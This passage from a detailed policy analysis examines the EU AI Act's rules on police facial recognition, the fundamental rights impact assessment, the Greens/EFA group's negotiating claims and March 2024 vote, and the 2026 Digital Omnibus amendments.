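The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion. If police also use a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use, so a supplier serving both markets might need two versions. Vogiatzoglou suspects that few companies would find this profitable and that the exclusion may have little effect in practice. It is hard to be confident about this because systems outside the Act do not have to be registered, and a supervisor can hardly check the purpose of a system it does not know about.

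### A robbery suspect at a demonstration

Suppose police are looking for a known man suspected of robbing a bank at gunpoint, a crime with a maximum sentence of more than four years, and they believe he will attend a demonstration. The rules would differ as follows.

| Rules | Scanning the crowd live | Searching a recording afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 2021 | Allowed if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves | Allowed under the high-risk rules, with no case-by-case approval |
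| Parliament's mandate, 2023 | Prohibited | Prohibited unless the robbery counts as organised crime and a judge approves first |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Allowed if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves | Allowed, with approval requested within 48 hours at the latest |
| National-security exclusion | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

The draft and the adopted Act lead to the same result, though the Act sets more conditions. If the man had committed a robbery alone and unarmed, neither text would allow a live search for him, because the only robbery on either list is "organised or armed robbery". Under the Act, police could still record the demonstration and search the footage for him afterwards.

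The Act has no special protection for demonstrations. The approving authority must consider the consequences for everyone concerned, and it might refuse if officers could arrest the man at home. But if it agrees, the camera will scan every demonstrator, the effect on political life Lagodinsky had warned about.

Police could not credibly invoke national security to find this man, because the Court distinguished threats to national security from ordinary offences, even serious ones, in the 2020 judgment. Investigate Europe's warning that police with national-security concerns could "freely" target demonstrations is therefore too broad, especially where they use the same system for ordinary policing. The exclusion matters more if an intelligence service scans the same crowd for suspected terrorists with a system it uses only for that purpose. Only national law and the other protections described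 above would then limit the scanning.

### How the Greens described the deal

Greens/EFA published its account of the deal in early 2024 under the names of Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Patrick Breyer. They wrote that they had sought a complete ban on live identification throughout the trilogues but met resistance from the member states. For recorded footage, they first sought a ban and later very strict limits. They regretted that the limit to serious crimes had "not made it into the final AI Act text". That statement is accurate and more candid than Parliament's announcement.

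They also took credit for a clarification that countries may adopt stricter rules on both live identification and identification from recorded footage. The Council's list already included this for recorded footage but not explicitly for live use, so Parliament's negotiators may have gained something on live use.

The three MEPs also cited the figure of more than 6,000 wanted suspects here. With that many suspects, police would rarely lack a name to put in an application. But they would also need grounds to expect a particular suspect at a particular place and time, so the figure does not show how often they could scan a crowd.

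In their account, the MEPs also wrote that "some" feared governments would treat the conditions as an "instruction manual" and that opposing live identification in principle would become politically harder. They did not say whether they shared this fear. In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), the campaigner Ella Jakubowska went further, saying the EU had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition". This overstates the legal effect, because the Act does not authorise police to use the technology without a national law, and no EU-wide ban existed before it. The political worry is harder to dismiss, because a minister can now present a surveillance law as following European rules.

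The account does not mention the national-security exclusion, although the exclusion can remove every safeguard the three MEPs describe. No separate statement by Lagodinsky about the exclusion has been found from December 2023 to February 2024, so it is unclear what he thought of it or how hard he fought it.

Other Greens were more content. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told the Bundestag committee that the result on biometrics was very close to what Germany had proposed and that she had feared worse. *The world's first AI law*, by the German Green MEP Erik Marquardt, describes the group as satisfied. It lists the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance among the group's concessions and a ban on live identification among its successes, but doesn't mention the exceptions to that ban.

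### National use since February 2025

The Greens wrote in early 2024 that no national law had yet brought live facial recognition to Europe. In the summer of 2025, the German state of Hesse began using it around Frankfurt's main station, according to *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Left party in the Bundestag. The motion calls this the first regular use in Germany and a breach in the dam. It adds that the federal interior ministry had drafted far-reaching powers for biometric identification, while the government's bill to implement the AI Act contained no limits on it.

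The Act permits Germany to prohibit all remote biometric identification. In March 2024 AlgorithmWatch (2024) urged members of the Bundestag to do so, pointing to the coalition's own commitments on biometric surveillance. Some Green, Social Democratic and FDP members had publicly supported stricter national limits. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing a ban.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 offences in Annex II of the AI Act, so the exception for suspects would not allow police to scan the marchers live. If police photographed the crowd and matched the faces later, the legality would depend partly on how long they waited, and the Act still does not specify how much delay turns real-time identification into "post" identification.

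The Greens had promised to fight any such plans politically. They wrote that a national law allowing live identification "should be contested in court", but did not say who would bring the case. It is unclear whether the group has supported a lawsuit against the German or the Hungarian rules.

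## The safeguards the Greens won and their vote in March 2024

When Parliament voted on the final text on 13 March 2024, the Greens defended it mainly by citing measures unrelated to police cameras. In a Greens/EFA statement that day, Lagodinsky listed partial bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and categorisation, a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment, environmental obligations, and high-risk status for AI used in migration. Van Sparrentak promised that people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as parents had in the Dutch child benefits scandal.

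That scandal is a useful test of the new safeguards. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their childcare benefits back. It used a risk model that treated not having Dutch citizenship as a warning sign.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Commission's draft placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops or sells a system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must carry out the impact assessment. A software company can test how accurate a benefits model is, but it doesn't know which families an authority will use the model to check or who will handle their complaints.

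Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools and hospitals, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty covers all of the Act's listed high-risk areas except critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must do the same if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private companies are exempt, so an employer that ranks job applicants with high-risk software does not have to assess how it affects their rights.

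The Dutch model would almost certainly count as high-risk today, and the tax authority would have to write down:

- how it will use the model, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk;
- how staff will supervise it;
- what the authority will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how parents can complain.

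The authority would send the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire from the Commission's AI Office. Deployers may be excused from this notification if the regulator has allowed a system into use early for exceptional reasons such as public security. They can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and build on one made under data protection law, but they must update their assessment when circumstances change.

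Parliament had wanted considerably more in its 2023 mandate.

| | Parliament's mandate, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the assessment | All deployers of high-risk systems in the listed areas, except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers, with the same exception |
| Content | Also a check against fundamental rights law, risks to vulnerable groups and effects on the environment | Affected groups, specific risks, human oversight and remedies |
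| Consultation | Larger deployers seek comments from affected groups and public watchdogs, with six weeks to reply | Not required |
| No plan to reduce the risks | The deployer must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
| Publication | Public authorities and the largest technology platforms publish a summary | Public authorities publish a summary, except for police and migration systems |

The most serious loss was the rule that barred deployers from using a system if they had no plan to reduce its risks. Under Article 27, the tax authority could record that foreign parents were more likely to face false accusations, name a complaints office, notify the regulator and then start using the model. Discrimination law might still stop it, and the regulator could investigate. But the Act's list of fines for deployers covers their duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so any penalty for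 skipping the assessment depends on national law.

There is a reasonable case for exempting most private companies. People can rarely choose another tax office, and a small firm may not have anyone qualified to assess fundamental rights. Neither reason explains why negotiators also dropped the consultation and the stopping rule for public bodies. The remaining obligation is mostly a duty to document. It could still have helped the Dutch parents, who struggled for years to find out why the authority had singled them out, because a court or journalist could have requested the documents.

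### Explanations, registration, migration and energy

The right to an explanation, in Article 86, would have helped these parents more directly. People can ask a deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, if the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament had also wanted deployers to explain the input data, which for these parents would have included their nationality. EU or national law can restrict the right. Van Sparrentak therefore promised too much with "never again", although the Act does give people a way to ask for an explanation when a computer refuses them.

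Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the impact assessment. Parliament had wanted the database to be freely accessible, and anyone will be able to look up entries such as a town's benefits software. But police, border and asylum authorities register in the closed section described earlier, so the public will not be able to look up a lie detector used on asylum seekers, for example. These authorities also do not have to file the summary.

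Lagodinsky correctly said that AI for migration "is deemed high-risk", but the Commission had already proposed that classification for lie detectors, risk assessments and software that helps examine asylum applications. The final list adds systems that detect or identify people at borders and leaves out those that check travel documents. AI in the EU's large migration and police databases must comply by the end of 2030 if it is in use before August 2027. In June 2022 Lagodinsky had wanted to ban lie detectors, credit scoring and automated welfare decisions, so the high-risk rules were a fallback for all three.

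The environmental provisions are limited. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document their known or estimated energy consumption, mainly for regulators, and most open-source models are exempt. The Commission must request technical standards on saving energy, and companies may sign voluntary codes. Van Sparrentak told Parliament she would have wanted "binding environmental standards". Her remark reflects the result more accurately than Lagodinsky's phrase "environmental obligations".

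### Who can take the credit

Other groups also demanded the impact assessment, although the Greens said they had secured these gains through their own efforts. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that the Social Democrats argued for it in June 2022 and that several other groups agreed. Benifei called it a crucial point missing from the Commission's proposal. The Greens supported it, but it cannot be shown that they proposed it first.

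The Greens' environmental demands are easier to trace. Lagodinsky's March 2022 definition of harm included environmental damage, though Parliament as a whole later adopted environmental well-being as a general principle.

Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member of the Greens' group who drafted the culture and education committee's opinion, says he negotiated a smaller safeguard, the rules for software that monitors students during online exams. Lagodinsky had tried to ban such software, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Kolaja voted against the Act.

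### The debate and the vote

Van Sparrentak spoke for the group on 12 March, and Lagodinsky spoke later in the debate. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), he conceded that the law was "weaker than the regulation that we, as this Parliament, have wished" but called it "much better" than "an AI Wild West". He said he would have loved a complete ban on biometric facial recognition and a comprehensive ban on using AI to observe behaviour.

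Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate who had published the group's account of the deal with the two negotiators, reached the opposite conclusion. He described a Europe in which cameras scan every face to find one suspect, software reports unusual behaviour to the police and algorithms flag people as lying to officials. He said the Act did not prohibit governments from using any of these technologies. He was right about behaviour analysis and largely right about lie detectors, but the Act prohibits live identification unless a country passes a law to use the exceptions.

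Breyer had already objected when the committees approved the deal in February. In European Pirates' *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* (2024), he called the Act "an instruction manual" for governments that wanted biometric mass surveillance. The joint account with Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak had attributed this fear only to "some", evidently including Breyer. He also warned of "racial classification of persons", which probably overstates what the badly worded police exception allows.

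Kolaja's explanation was more balanced. He told the European Pirates (2024) that AI needed rules and that the Act had good parts, but that the bad parts outweighed them because national governments had added a legal framework for "widespread snooping".

Parliament adopted the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists 58 Greens/EFA members in favour, six against and none abstaining. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak voted in favour. Four of the six who voted against were the group's Pirates: Breyer, Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. The other two were the French MEPs Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, neither of whom spoke in the debate.

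The Left, which had also fought for the bans, voted 21 to 4 against the act, with four abstentions. Its German member Cornelia Ernst welcomed better protection for workers but said a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban on live facial recognition. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member, would rather Europe had been second to legislate than signalled that spying on citizens was acceptable. Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur who had accused Spain of departing from the deal, abstained. She thought Parliament had improved the Commission's proposal but wanted stronger civil rights and more enthusiasm for innovation.

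### "Quantum leap" and "could have been more robust"

In his press statement, Lagodinsky called the Act "a quantum leap towards ethical and sustainable AI governance". He also said that "the protections against facial recognition could have been more robust", but that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal.

These judgements are compatible because they use different comparisons. Europe previously had no general law on AI, and compared with that the Act was a large step. The Commission's draft had no impact assessment by deployers, no right to an explanation and no bans on emotion recognition or predictive policing. The final text also tightened the conditions for live identification and added an approval procedure for some searches of recorded footage. Lagodinsky could defend the word "substantially", though it is generous for the facial recognition changes.

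In his press statement, Lagodinsky did not compare the Act with his own demands. In June 2022 he had asked for a ban on both live and later identification, but the Act allows both under conditions. His phrase "could have been more robust" puts this mildly, and he was franker in his speech the day before.

Lagodinsky overstated the Act's protections when he told Parliament in his speech that "indiscriminate mass surveillance is no more possible". The Act prohibits untargeted searches, but a lawful live search for one suspect still scans everyone who walks past, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. He also blurred who was responsible when he expressed regret about behavioural observation. The member states defeated the strict ban on facial recognition, but Parliament had rejected the ban on analysing behaviour in June 2023, and he had not signed the amendment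 proposing it.

His "Wild West" comparison is weakest for police use of live biometric identification, where the Greens had lost the most. Without the AI Act, Europe would have had no specific ban on the practice, but EU data protection law already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The Act added more protection for job applicants and people on benefits.

A yes vote was still defensible. Rejecting or amending the agreement would have reopened talks three months before a European election, with governments that had just refused the bans the Greens wanted. Nothing suggests that new talks would have produced a stricter text, and they would have delayed the bans already agreed. Other parties may also be less willing to make concessions to a group that helps negotiate a deal and then votes against it.

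Parliament would still have passed the law by 465 votes to 104 if all 58 of the group's supporters had voted against it, so the Greens were not choosing between this law and no law. Their yes votes neither saved the impact assessment nor made facial recognition legal, which weakens both sides' claims. The Greens did decide how the group would present the compromise, and here the Pirates had a point, because a government defending a new surveillance law can now say that most Greens voted for the European rules behind it.

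The Greens could have abstained with an explanation, as Hahn did, to record their objection without rejecting the safeguards. They may have thought this an odd choice for a group that wanted credit for the impact assessment. Their view had two sides, both of which appear in the public statements from that week. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024), in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, also saw basic safeguards alongside "glaring loopholes", and called on the member states to close them.

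### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of the high-risk duties, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, more than two years after the vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, which would delay them. Parliament adopted the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

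According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used by police and border authorities, now start on 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, Article 27 had therefore not yet required any welfare office, hospital or bank to assess its AI. Only police using live identification already need such an assessment, which Article 5 has required since February 2025.

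The EU justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. That is a good reason to give software companies more time, but a weaker one to delay the impact assessment, since a welfare office can describe whom its software affects without a European standard, although it needs information from the provider. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that companies will rush systems that do not comply onto the market before the new date. They have an incentive to, because the Act's transition rules largely exempt systems already on sale until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for those meant for public authorities.

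Accounts differ on what happened to Article 27. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), published after the political agreement in May, said that the impact assessment had been "left protected". *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the changes. Both can be true if the duty survived with more flexibility for deployers, but then "protected" is too strong, even without the sixteen-month delay.

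Gregorová, who had voted against the Act in 2024, later negotiated the changes to it for the Greens with van Sparrentak. The group's statement quotes both women but not Lagodinsky. Gregorová said the Greens had managed to "secure a clear ban" on nudifiers, apps that create fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Greens again shared the credit, as Michael McNamara, the liberal co-rapporteur, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate.

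On product rules, Parliament was less friendly to the Greens' aims than in 2023. Its lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari of the EPP, told Agence Europe that Parliament had wanted to move the AI rules for products covered by 12 laws into those laws (*EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). The Council accepted this only for machinery, an exemption Germany had demanded. Despite this exemption, Van Sparrentak said that "industry exemptions will not prevail over our safety".

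The negotiators also saved part of the public register. A provider can decide that its system, although used in a high-risk area, is not high-risk because it does only a minor task. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring such providers to register. The final law keeps the requirement but reduces the information they must publish. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says this will make these systems harder for campaigners to track. If a provider wrongly exempts a benefits model, the deployer will see no reason to carry out an impact assessment, and the register may be the only place where an outsider can notice the mistake.
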